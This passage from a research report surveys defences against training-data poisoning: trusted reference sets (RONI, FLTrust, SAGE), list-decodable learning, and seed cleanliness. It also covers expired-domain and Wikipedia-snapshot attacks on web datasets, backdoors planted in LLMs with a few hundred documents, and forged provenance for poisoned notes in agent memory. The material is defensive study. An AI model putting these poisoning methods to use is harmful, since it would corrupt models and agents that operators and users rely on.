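The largest models in the from-scratch experiments had 13 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading commercial models. Larger models have been easier to poison so far, so there is no sign that size alone will protect them. Most of the planted behaviours were also simple: a fixed command, a change of language or a collapse into nonsense. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviours need more poison. Hu and colleagues don't know whether an attacker could plant a behaviour that adapts to its surroundings, such as adding a different subtle flaw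 to each program the model writes.

The difficulty of planting a backdoor depends partly on how complex its trigger is. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, points out that a model can acquire a backdoor through the labels of poisoned examples only by learning the rule that separates triggers from other inputs. The attacker must therefore supply enough examples for the model to learn that rule. If no efficient method can learn it, an attacker cannot realistically supply enough of this poison to plant the backdoor. In tests on models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, a trigger based on a single secret position was learnable, while one based on a problem that cryptographers consider hard never worked better than chance. This limit comes from the difficulty of the rule, so it is the same however much clean data the model starts with.

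## Can a small trusted set do the work of a large one?

A small trusted set can replace a large clean seed for some purposes, if the operator uses the set to judge incoming data rather than to outweigh that data. Researchers have defended spam filters, image classifiers and shared training systems this way with between 22 and about 1,000 trusted examples, in some tests even when most contributors were hostile. The main weakness is that a small set contains few unusual cases, and poison that does no harm on the trusted examples usually gets through.

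### What determines the size

The clean initial set has to grow in proportion to the amount of poison it must resist. To stop 10,000 poisoned points from moving a full-memory centroid detector by half its radius, the operator needs about 15,400 clean points.

A trusted reference set is kept separate from the incoming data, so poisoned examples can't dilute it. Its size depends on how precise a measurement the operator needs. If a classifier is right 90% of the time, an estimate of its accuracy from 100 trusted cases has a standard error of 3 percentage points, and one from 10,000 cases has a standard error of 0.3. So 100 cases are enough to detect a fall of ten percentage points, but detecting a fall of one point takes about 10,000. These figures don't depend on how many poisoned examples the attacker sends. More incoming data means more tests and therefore more chance errors, but to offset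 them the set usually only has to grow with the logarithm of the number of tests.

### Rejecting emails that do harm

Nelson and colleagues proposed a defence called Reject On Negative Impact alongside their 2008 attacks on SpamBayes. For each new email, the defender draws 20 emails from an existing pool, trains one filter on those 20 and another on the same 20 plus the new email, and compares the two filters on 50 other emails from the pool. The defender does this five times with fresh draws, and leaves the new email out of the training set if it makes the filter noticeably worse on average.

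Training on only 20 emails magnifies the effect of the new one. Suppose a word appears in a fifth of legitimate emails and in no spam. With ten emails of each kind, one attack email containing the word raises the word's spam score from 0.17 to 0.36. With 5,000 of each kind, the score rises only from 0.0005 to 0.0015, and no test could detect the harm.

The defence caught every dictionary attack email in this trial and flagged none of 120 ordinary spam messages. Each attack email reduced the number of legitimate emails the filter classified correctly by an average of at least 6.8, while no ordinary spam message reduced it by an average of more than 4.4.

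Nelson later ran a larger test with a pool of about 1,000 emails, using three pairs of training and test sets with 100 emails in each set. The defence used another 50 emails to measure how much ordinary mail changes the filter's accuracy, and rejected any email whose effect was more than three standard deviations below the median change. It again caught every dictionary attack email, but also rejected about 3% of ordinary mail. With no attack under way, this reduced the share of legitimate email that the filter recognised from 97% to 95%, but raised the share of spam it recognised from 80% to 87%.

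The defence largely failed against attacks on a particular future email, such as a rival's bid. It rejected 7% of the attack emails when the attacker knew a tenth of the target's words, and 25% when the attacker knew them all. Even then, the filter classified 79% of the target emails as spam or unsure. The attack hardly affected the emails used for testing, because few of them resembled the target.

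Each dictionary email in these tests contained a whole dictionary. Because the defence tests emails one at a time, an attacker could probably also evade it by splitting the dictionary among many emails, keeping the harm from each one below the threshold.

### Scoring the participants in shared training

In federated learning, many phones or organisations train a shared model without handing over their data. In each round, a server sends out the current model, and each participant trains it on private data and returns an update, a list of proposed changes to the model's weights. If the server simply averages the updates, one malicious participant can change the weights to any values it chooses by sending a large enough update.

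Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *FLTrust*, gave the server a small clean dataset from which it computes an update of its own, g₀. The server then compares the direction of each participant's update, gᵢ, with the direction of g₀. The measure is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposed. This is the participant's trust score, TSᵢ, except that the server replaces negative values with zero. Finally, it rescales every update to the length of its own and takes the weighted average:

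g = Σ TSᵢ (‖g₀‖/‖gᵢ‖) gᵢ / Σ TSᵢ.

An update at 60 degrees to the server's therefore counts half as much as one in the same direction, and one that points backwards doesn't count at all. Sending a larger update gains the attacker nothing. Both precautions were necessary in tests on handwritten digits. When the server kept the negative scores, attacks raised the error rate to 90% or more, and when it didn't rescale the updates, an attack that used very large ones raised it to 94%.

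With both in place and 20 of the 100 participants malicious, the error on the digits stayed at 5% or 6% under every attack, compared with 5% when nobody attacked. The error of Krum, an earlier method that looks for outliers without trusted data, rose from 10% to 91% under an attack designed for it. Cao and colleagues also designed an attack against their own method. Depending on the dataset, the method withstood it with 40% to 60% of participants malicious, though they acknowledge that stronger attacks may exist.

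Cao and colleagues tried clean sets of 50 to 500 examples and found that 100 were enough, since larger sets helped only slightly. A model trained on those 100 alone had an error of 21%, so the shared model learned mostly from the participants. Under the adapted attack, the shared model's error was 6% when the server used its own update only to score the participants' updates, but 94% when it also added that update to the average with a full trust score. Cao and colleagues attribute the poorer results of this variant to the small size of the clean set, whose update takes weight from those of honest participants.

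For a simplified case, they also proved a bound on the final error that holds for any number of malicious participants. The bound shrinks with the square root of the clean set's size, so halving it takes about four times as many clean examples. The proof assumes that the clean examples come from the same distribution as the participants' data and that the loss function is bowl-shaped, which isn't true of neural networks.

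That last condition matters in practice. Cao and colleagues tested this by drawing a growing share of the 100 clean examples from a single class. Both datasets in the table have ten classes, so a 10% share makes the set balanced.

| Share from one class | Digits, no attack | Digits, adapted attack | CIFAR-10, no attack | CIFAR-10, adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 6% | 18% | 20% |
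| 40% | 6% | 8% | 18% | 27% |
| 60% | 8% | 13% | 21% | 68% |
| 80% | 11% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 100% | 80% | 90% | 90% | 90% |

An error of 90% is no better than guessing. A moderately unbalanced set does little harm on its own but makes the model easier to attack, and a very unbalanced one ruins the model even without an attack.

### A short list and a few verified points

When most of the data are poisoned, no method can find the right answer from the data alone. If half the points cluster around one mean and half around another, the attacker's cluster can look exactly like an honest one. Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant (2016), in *Learning from Untrusted Data*, showed that a learner can still reduce the possibilities to a short list, then use a few verified points to choose from it. They call this semi-verified learning.

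Suppose that a fraction α of the points are honest, with a standard deviation of at most σ in any direction, and that the rest are arbitrary. Given at least 1/α points for every dimension of the data, their algorithm produces a list of roughly 1/α candidate means. With high probability, at least one of them is within a constant multiple of

σ√(log(2/α)/α)

of the true mean. If at least 51% of the points are honest, the list has a single entry and the learner needs no verified points.

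The list is short because each candidate answer needs support from a group of points at least as large as the honest group. If 10% of the data are honest, only about ten such groups can exist without much overlap, so the attacker can add only about nine false answers.

Choosing from the list then takes very little data. Suppose honest points follow a bell curve, one candidate is exactly right and every other candidate is at least four standard deviations from it. A single verified point is closer to a given wrong candidate than to the right one at most 2.3% of the time. This falls to 0.23% for the average of two verified points and 0.003% for the average of four. Two points are enough to choose among ten candidates with about a 2% risk of error, and four are enough for a thousand candidates with about a 3% risk. In general, the number of verified points needed grows with the logarithm of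 the number of candidates.

The number of dimensions doesn't matter for this choice, but it matters a great deal when verified points are the only data. In 1,000 dimensions, estimating the mean to within σ takes about 1,000 verified points. Charikar and colleagues also show that a single verified point can be enough for one class of prediction problems.

More poison mainly reduces accuracy. If the attacker's share rises from 90% to 99%, the list grows from about ten candidates to about a hundred, which only doubles the logarithm of its length. But the guaranteed error becomes about four times as large. The defender can use verified points to pick the best candidate, but not to improve that candidate if the whole list is inaccurate.

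Chen, Compton and colleagues (2025), in *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation*, found a way to reach any chosen accuracy ε when honest data follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. The number of verified points needed is about

log²(1/α)/ε⁴,

up to a constant factor, and is again independent of the dimension. Halving the error takes 16 times as many verified points. It also takes a much longer list, with a size of about e raised to the power log²(1/α)/ε². If a quarter of the data are honest and the target error is 0.1, that exponent is already about 192 before any constant factor. Chen and colleagues prove that no method can manage with a substantially shorter list, so very high accuracy remains out of practical reach.

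*A Data Prism* (Meister and Valiant, 2017) applied the same model to reviewers who each rate r items as good or bad. If honest reviewers make no mistakes, their share only has to exceed 1/2^r, which is about one in a thousand when each reviewer rates ten items. The number of ratings the operator must verify doesn't depend on the total number of items. But for 100 items, the method needs on the order of 10,000 reviewers when each rates two, and 10²⁰ when each rates ten. It also misclassifies a small share of the items. If nearly all the items are good, a handful of verified ones will almost never include the few bad ones, and finding those can mean checking a large part of the collection.

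### Learning from known poisons

An operator who inspects training data closely enough to certify clean examples may also find some poisoned ones. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) uses both kinds of example to clean a dataset. It is meant for clean-label attacks, in which the attacker alters images slightly and leaves their correct labels in place.

They first train a network on CIFAR-100, a separate collection of photographs, to place images of the same class close together. At each training step, the network predicts the labels of some images from their similarity to others whose labels it knows. They then freeze the network and use it to compare every image in the suspect dataset with the verified examples. Each verified example gets a weight that rises exponentially with its similarity to the suspect image, and the image's poison score is

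(total weight of the verified poisons)/(total weight of all verified examples).

The method removes images that score 0.5 or more. It isn't fitted to the verified examples, so it can't overfit them, however few there are.

The standard verified set for CIFAR-10 has 22 images: two clean ones from each of the ten classes, plus two poisons. With so few poisons, the method removes an image only if its average weight on the poisons is at least ten times its average weight on the clean examples.

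| Attack | Success without a defence | Success after cleaning |
|---|---|---|
| Bullseye Polytope, aimed at one image | 95–100% | 0% |
| Gradient Matching, aimed at one image | 75–100% | 0–5% |
| Narcissus, a backdoor | 91% | 13% |
| Wicked-BadNets, a backdoor | 90% | 27% |
| Wicked-SIG, a backdoor | 94% | 34% |
| Wicked-Blended, a backdoor | 94% | 46% |
| Bullseye Polytope on Tiny ImageNet | 30% | 10% |

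In the CIFAR-10 attacks aimed at a single image, the method found on average at least 480 of the 500 poisons among 50,000 images. It removed 1.5% to 2.0% of the dataset, and between a third and a half of the removed images were clean. A competing method called EPIC, which uses no verified examples, held one of the attacks to the same 5% success rate, but it discarded about 20,000 images, while the first method discarded about 900.

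Cleaning worked less well against backdoors, and it found only 126 of 250 poisons on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes. The choice of clean examples mattered more than their number. When Han and colleagues chose them at random rather than equally from each class, the method wrongly removed 1,500 to 2,200 images instead of a few hundred, and it needed about five known poisons to find most of the others.

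The method depends on the known poisons resembling the unknown ones. An attacker could make the poisons unlike one another, though this would probably make them less effective. Han and colleagues describe this attack but leave testing it to future work. Someone also has to find the first poisons, and in a study Han and colleagues cite, professional inspectors missed more than 86% of poisons of this kind.

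Other defences that check data or models against trusted examples often assume a larger set. Han and colleagues list methods that use 100 or 1,000 examples, and De-Pois, which uses 10,000 for CIFAR-10. With only 250, De-Pois's accuracy at detecting poison fell from about 0.9 to 0.7. A trusted set can also help repair a model after poisoning. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes a method that fine-tunes a teacher network and uses it, with a small clean subset, to correct a backdoored model. It also describes checks that compare a model's answers with an outside source, such as a database of biomedical facts, rather than with trusted examples.

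### Poison that passes the test

A reference set can only reveal harm to cases like the ones it contains, which is the main objection to relying on one. If a certain kind of email makes up one in a thousand messages, a random set of 100 messages has about a 10% chance of including one. Raising that chance to 95% takes about 3,000 messages, and measuring accuracy on such emails takes more. The reference set therefore has to be large when the target is rare, but its size depends on how rare the target is, not on the amount of poison.

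Against a backdoor, even a very large random sample may not help, because honest data rarely contain the trigger.

An operator can choose the trusted cases deliberately. For example, a company that fears its spam filter will block bids can put past bids in the set it uses to test the filter. This works only if the operator guesses what the attacker wants.

A defence can also measure something other than accuracy. FLTrust compares the direction of each update with that of the server's own update, so it can penalise an update that does no harm on the clean examples. Backdoor attacks succeeded at most 3% of the time against it, compared with up to 100% against ordinary averaging. But those attackers multiplied the size of their updates, which FLTrust's rescaling undoes. A more careful attacker could send an update that mostly agrees with the server's. If the part pointing towards a backdoor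 is perpendicular to the server's update and a fifth of the total length, the trust score is still 0.98 out of 1.

A third way is to compare images with known poisons, which can flag an image even if it does no visible harm. This helps only against an attack that someone has already noticed, and the results on backdoors show that many attempts can still succeed.

### Compared with a seed used as weight

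A reference set takes much less work to collect than a seed, but using it can require a lot of computation. A seed requires no extra computation after training. Nelson's larger version of Reject On Negative Impact trains at least three new filters for every incoming message, so a system that receives 14,500 items a day would have to train at least 43,500 filters a day. That is feasible for a simple spam filter but not for a large neural network. But FLTrust requires the server to compute only one more update per round, and SAGE checks 50,000 images in four minutes.

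Mistakes in a small set also matter more. If a centroid detector starts with a seed of 100,000 points, one poisoned point within the radius barely moves the centroid. Han and colleagues cite a defence with 100 supposedly clean images that did worse than random guessing when one of them was poisoned.

A large seed covers rare cases better than a small reference set does. If one message in a thousand is of a certain kind, a seed of a million messages contains about a thousand of them, and they all help counteract poison aimed at that kind. A reference set of 100 will probably contain none. Neither protects kinds of input that are missing from the trusted data, such as emails about a new product.

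When the data drift, a seed slows learning in proportion to its size. A reference set causes no delay as long as the new data agree with it, but it can completely block data that don't. Nelson warns that Reject On Negative Impact may exclude from training a new type of spam that looks more like the legitimate mail in the training set than like earlier spam. FLTrust would give honest participants a score of zero if their data had changed enough to pull the model in the opposite direction from the server's old examples. The operator can correct this by replacing the reference set, which takes effect at once and may require only a hundred new examples.

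## How can a seed be shown to be clean?

An operator can rarely show that a large seed is completely clean, but can limit how much poison it is likely to contain and how easily anyone could have tampered with it. This matters because every guarantee for a seed assumes that the attacker arrived after the seed was collected. An attacker who arrives earlier also avoids the admission rule, because no model exists yet to judge the first batch of data.

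### A centre that starts in the wrong place

Suppose that a fraction p of a centroid detector's seed is poison, placed L radii from the mean of the honest points in the direction of the target. The mean of the whole seed is then

(1 − p) × 0 + p × L = pL

radii from where it should be. Ten poisoned points in a seed of 1,000, each 50 radii away, move the starting centre half a radius. An attacker who arrived after the seed was complete would need about 649 points to do the same.

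If the poisoned share stays at 1%, a larger seed displaces the centre just as far as a smaller one, but correcting it takes more honest points. To bring the centre back from 0.5 radii to 0.1, a full-memory learner needs at least four times as many honest points as the seed contains, or 4,000 for a seed of 1,000 and 400,000 for a seed of 100,000. At the Fraunhofer institute's rate of traffic, the first correction would take less than seven hours and the second about four weeks. A finite-window learner recovers sooner because it discards the poison along with the rest of the seed, but a pinned seed keeps the centre displaced permanently.

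A larger seed helps if the attacker can contribute only a fixed number of points at a fixed distance. Ten points 50 radii away move the mean of 100,000 points by only 0.005 radii. But without an admission rule, the attacker can place points as far away as the measurements allow.

Points that far away are easy to find, so the operator should look for them before the first fit. The median is a safer reference than the mean because a few extreme points hardly move it. If the operator removes everything more than two radii from the honest centre, the attacker needs a quarter of the seed to move the mean half a radius. With a cutoff of one radius, the attacker needs half the seed, a larger share than the 39% of the final training set that a patient attacker needs after the seed is complete.

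### Expired domains

Many large image datasets are lists of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the images separately, sometimes years after the list was compiled. By then some domain names have expired, and anyone can buy them and put different images at the old addresses. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, calculated how much of each dataset an attacker could control this way.

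| Dataset | Released | Images on expired domains | Minimum share an attacker could buy for $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 2010 | 6.48% | 0.32% |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 4.51% | 0.61% |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 0.71% | 0.05% |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 1.51% | 0.10% |
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 0.29% | 0.01% |

An attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images, for $60. In a local simulation, 1,000 poisoned images were enough to make a model misclassify a chosen image 60% of the time, and to make a safety filter wrongly flag a chosen image more than 90% of the time.

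A newly released list is not safe either. COYO-700M took nearly a year to compile, and on the day of its release an attacker could have bought control of 0.1% of its images for less than $1,000. Carlini and colleagues bought several expired domains from each dataset and monitored requests to them. They counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They also looked for signs of earlier attacks of this kind and found none.

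### Edits timed to a snapshot

Wikipedia's editors remove most vandalism quickly, but many training sets use copies of the encyclopedia that Wikipedia publishes twice a month. If a malicious edit is online when the copying program reaches the article, it stays in that copy even after an editor removes it from the site.

The program works through the articles in a predictable order. Carlini and colleagues could usually predict to within about 30 minutes when it would reach a given article, and about a third of the corrections they studied took more than an hour. From this they estimated that an attacker could poison 6.5% of the English articles. Across the other languages they studied, the median was 8.2% and the highest was 25.3%. Bans and limits on editing would make such large shares hard to reach in practice.

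An attacker may need far fewer. English Wikipedia has more than six million articles, so a thousandth of the estimated share would be about 400 articles. Souly and colleagues planted their gibberish backdoor with only 250 documents.

### Checksums and delays

Checksums are the defence against expired domains. A checksum is a short code calculated from a file, and the code changes if anyone alters the file. The dataset's compiler publishes a checksum for each image, and the user's download program discards any image that doesn't match.

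By the 2024 revision of the paper, six of the datasets had published checksums, and Carlini and colleagues had given the most popular download program an option to verify them. But three large datasets released after the first version of the paper still had no checksums.

Checksums also reject images with harmless changes, such as resizing. Of the 3.3 million images in a dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the originals. A more tolerant checksum would accept more of them, but an attacker can design a poisoned image to pass it. And a match only proves that an image is the one the dataset's compiler saw, not that it was clean at the time.

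For Wikipedia, the researchers proposed copying the articles in random order over 24 hours. Since editors take about 2.5 hours on average to detect vandalism, this would protect about 90% of articles from a single malicious edit. Wikipedia could also hold each copy for a day and apply corrections from trusted editors before releasing it. Waiting a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of malicious edits caught from 50% to 90%. Researchers at Wikimedia, which runs the site, acknowledged the weakness, but the paper doesn't report that they adopted either defence.

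### How many examples to check by hand

An operator can inspect a random sample to put a probable upper limit on how much of the seed is poisoned. If a fraction p of the seed is poisoned, the chance that n randomly chosen examples are all clean is (1 − p)^n, which falls below 5% once n is about 3/p. An operator who checks 299 examples and finds no poison can therefore be 95% confident that less than 1% of the seed is poisoned, provided they can recognise a poisoned example when they see one.

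| Limit on the poisoned share | Checks if the inspector spots all poison | Checks if the inspector spots 14% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 213 |
| 1% | 299 | about 2,140 |
| 0.1% | about 3,000 | about 21,400 |
| 0.01% | about 30,000 | about 214,000 |

The size of the seed doesn't affect these numbers, so sampling is practical for a centroid detector, where the harm depends on the poisoned share. If the operator has removed everything more than three radii from the honest centre, 299 clean checks limit the error in the starting centre to about 0.03 radii.

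Sampling is much less useful where a fixed number of poisoned examples is enough for an attack, because the number of checks needed grows in proportion to the size of the collection. In a collection of 100 million documents, 250 poisoned ones make up 0.00025%, and ruling out that many would take about 1.2 million checks.

The last column of the table reflects a test in *META-SIFT* (Zeng, Pan and colleagues, 2022), in which 48 professional annotators looked for poison in sets of 1,000 small photographs, 10% of them poisoned. The annotators missed about 8% of the images whose labels alone had been changed, and 11% of those with changes to both image and label. They missed more than 86% of those where the attacker had altered the image but left the correct label.

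The inspectors flagged roughly 14% of the subtle poison and mistakenly flagged about 9% of the clean images. An inspector's verdict therefore provides very little evidence either way, and a completely clean sample would seldom pass. The photographs were tiny, so people might do better with larger ones. Han and colleagues point out that subtle poison requires careful examination of every image, so the work grows in proportion to the number checked.

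Checking every example makes more sense for a small trusted reference set. One method for removing backdoors uses 1,000 trusted images. It reduced the attack's success rate to 13% when the set was clean, but only to 82% when the set contained eight poisoned images.

### Data from before the threat

Data that predate any motive for poisoning make a trustworthy seed only if the operator has a copy saved at that time, because old URLs may now lead to new content. In the table of datasets, PubFig had both the oldest list of URLs and the largest share of images on expired domains.

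A checksum published when the data were saved lets the operator confirm that a copy hasn't changed since. It doesn't show which date is early enough to come before any poisoning, and for text from the public web there may be no such date.

### Records of origin

A record of origin shows where each item came from and who has changed it since. In May 2025, the US National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI and partner agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the UK published the guidance *AI Data Security*. They recommend tracking the origin of data in a signed log that allows additions but no deletions, verifying data with checksums, and authenticating revisions with digital signatures. They also describe the attacks that use expired domains and timed edits.

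*Forget to Improve* (Wu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested how much such records can help in an experiment on the stored memory of AI agents. These agents save notes from earlier tasks and consult them later, so an attacker who can get a note into the memory can influence what the agent does. The paper's system scores each note by its expected usefulness minus its expected harm, divided by its size. The estimate of harm includes a provenance term based on whether the note came from the agent itself, another agent or an outside source, how it has been reinforced across sessions, and how much it reads like an instruction.

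With four poisoned notes injected, attacks succeeded 75% of the time when the agent kept everything, and never when it used the full score. Removing only the provenance term brought the success rate back to 75%, with almost no change in accuracy on the agent's tasks. The poisoned notes were written to look useful, so the rest of the score didn't stop the attack.

The full score blocked every attack that used two to 15 poisoned notes. But when the attacker forged the records so that the notes seemed to come from the agent itself, the attack success rate rose to 30% with 15 notes. The remaining protection may have come from the check for instruction-like wording. If so, an attacker who also disguised the wording could succeed more often. The provenance term combines wording with origin, so the experiment doesn't show how well records of origin would work alone.

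Digital signatures make records harder to forge, but someone has to decide whose signatures to trust. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* that defences based on provenance need coordination between institutions that doesn't yet exist. Carlini and colleagues suggest a public log of each dataset's addresses, captions and checksums, so that a compromised supplier couldn't secretly give different users different data. Even a perfect record only identifies the source, which may have been malicious from the start.

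### Sifting clean examples out of a suspect dataset

Zeng and colleagues' Meta-Sift method looks for a clean subset without starting from any trusted examples. It relies on the idea that a model trained only on clean data will do badly on poisoned data. It therefore tries to split the dataset so that a model trained on one part makes the largest possible errors on the other.

Testing every division would take far too long, so a small network gives each example a weight between 0 and 1 based on the model's error on it. Training adjusts the weights to increase the errors on the low-weight examples. The method repeats this several times, scoring randomly cropped, rotated, flipped and blurred copies of the images, then averages the weights and keeps the highest-scoring images from each class.

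Zeng and colleagues used Meta-Sift to select 1,000 of the 50,000 images in CIFAR-10 under 12 kinds of attack, and none of the selected images was poisoned. The same was true of selections from three subsets of ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. Five older methods usually let some poison through and were often worse than choosing at random. Two attacks designed against Meta-Sift failed to get any poison into the 1,000 images.

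The method assumes that poison makes up less than half of each class. It also becomes less reliable as the selection grows. On traffic signs, it stayed highly accurate against a subtle backdoor only up to about 2,000 images, or 5% of the dataset. Zeng and colleagues say this is too few to train a good model directly, so the selected images are better suited as a trusted reference set than as a seed.

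Later tests were less favourable to Meta-Sift. *Secure Transfer Learning* (2025) examined a common shortcut, in which the operator retrains only the last few layers of a network that someone else has trained. It reports that Meta-Sift let poison through in this setting even from simple backdoors, especially with noisy images such as photographs of house numbers.

Han and colleagues tried to remove poison with Meta-Sift by discarding the 1,000 images it rated least likely to be clean. This removed at most about 105 of the 500 poisoned images in CIFAR-10. Meta-Sift wasn't designed for this, and a method can be good at finding a few clean examples yet leave most of the poison in the rest. *Backdoor Secrets Unveiled* (2024) had already pointed out that using Meta-Sift to find poison requires knowing the poisoned share or guessing a cut-off.

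*Secure Transfer Learning* describes an alternative that selects images which stay in the largest group of their class and keep the same nearest neighbours through the layers of the network. When it selected 1% of each class, the selection was completely clean in 212 of 225 tests. The method also assumes that most of each class is clean.

To expand this small set, the researchers then trained the network on the suspect data together with deliberately mislabelled copies of the selected images. This made the network much worse at classifying clean images than poisoned ones. The images it got most wrong were probably clean, so the researchers added them to the set. On CIFAR-10, this produced sets of 10,000 images with at most seven poisoned ones, whereas a random choice would have included about 250.
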